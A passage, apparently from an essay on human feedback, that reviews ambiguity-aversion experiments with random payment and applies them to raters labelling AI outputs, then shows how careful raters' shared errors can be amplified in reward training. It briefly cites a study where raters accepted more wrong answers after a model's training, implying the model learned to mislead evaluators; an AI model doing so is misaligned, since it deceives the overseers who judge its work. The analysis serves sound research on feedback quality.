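Participants saw a bag with one red chip and one blue chip, and a second bag with two chips of unknown colours. They could win €10 by betting on the first bag or €10.20 by betting on the second. Anyone who gave up the extra 20 cents to avoid the unknown bag was classified as strictly ambiguity-averse. In one group, each person picked a colour and made a single choice between the bags. The others made a choice for each colour, knowing that a die roll would decide which choice counted.

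| Group | Participants | Share strictly averse |
|---|---|---|
| One choice | 84 | 50.0% |
| Two choices, die rolled before choosing | 87 | 28.7% |
| Two choices, die rolled after the chips were drawn | 87 | 25.3% |

A person who bets on the unknown bag for both colours has a 50% chance of winning whatever chip comes out, because the die is equally likely to select either colour. The two bets hedge each other, like the opposite bets in the discussion of linking. Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the ambiguity-averse participants combined their choices like this, while the other half took each choice separately. Participants in two more groups made six choices each and showed about as much aversion as those who made two. The choice patterns weren't random, and the most common one in both two-choice groups was to pick the unknown bag twice.

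A smaller follow-up with 215 people, cut short by the pandemic, found no significant difference between any two groups. When Baillon and colleagues pooled the groups, random payment lowered strict aversion by 11 points, with a p-value of 0.093. They also looked for people who hedge by tossing a mental coin, as Raiffa suggested, and found no sign of them. This suggests that the rater who presses "can't tell" for 45 cents may not think of tossing a coin, which would earn her 50 cents on average.

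If raters behave like these participants, their labels could depend on what else is in the batch. Suppose a maxmin rater has 100 reviews of unfamiliar proofs and can't tell which reviews are good, only that between 40% and 90% of them are. The company will check one label at random and pay her if it is correct. If she labels every review "good", her chance of being paid could be as low as 40%. If she labels a random half "good" and the rest "bad", her chance is 50% however many are good. But if 65 of the reviews are good, the first approach gives 65 correct labels and the second only about 50. A rater who treated each label separately wouldn't see this hedge. The example is hypothetical, and raters may be less likely to combine decisions spread over a working day than two choices on one sheet of paper.

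Random payment can also hide the attitude a researcher wants to measure. In the test described earlier for separating pessimism from ambiguity aversion, a rater values two bets, one that an answer is good and one that it is bad. If she knows that one of them will be picked at random for payment, she may treat the pair as a hedge and appear neutral to ambiguity. A researcher could avoid this by giving the two bets to different groups of raters and comparing the averages.

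### When honest raters are wrong

Even a perfect payment scheme can only get raters to report what they believe. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, raters earned more for correct verdicts but still accepted more wrong answers after the model's training.

Paying raters to be careful can strengthen a mistake they share, because it removes random choices that would otherwise weaken the mistake's effect on training. Suppose 80% of careful raters sincerely prefer a review with an invented bug to an equally polished one without it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, their choices imply a difference in reward of 1.39. With the penalty weight $\beta$ at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the invented bug by 16. If the same raters were careless and picked at random half the time, only 65% of their choices would favour that review, and training would multiply the odds by about 3.4.
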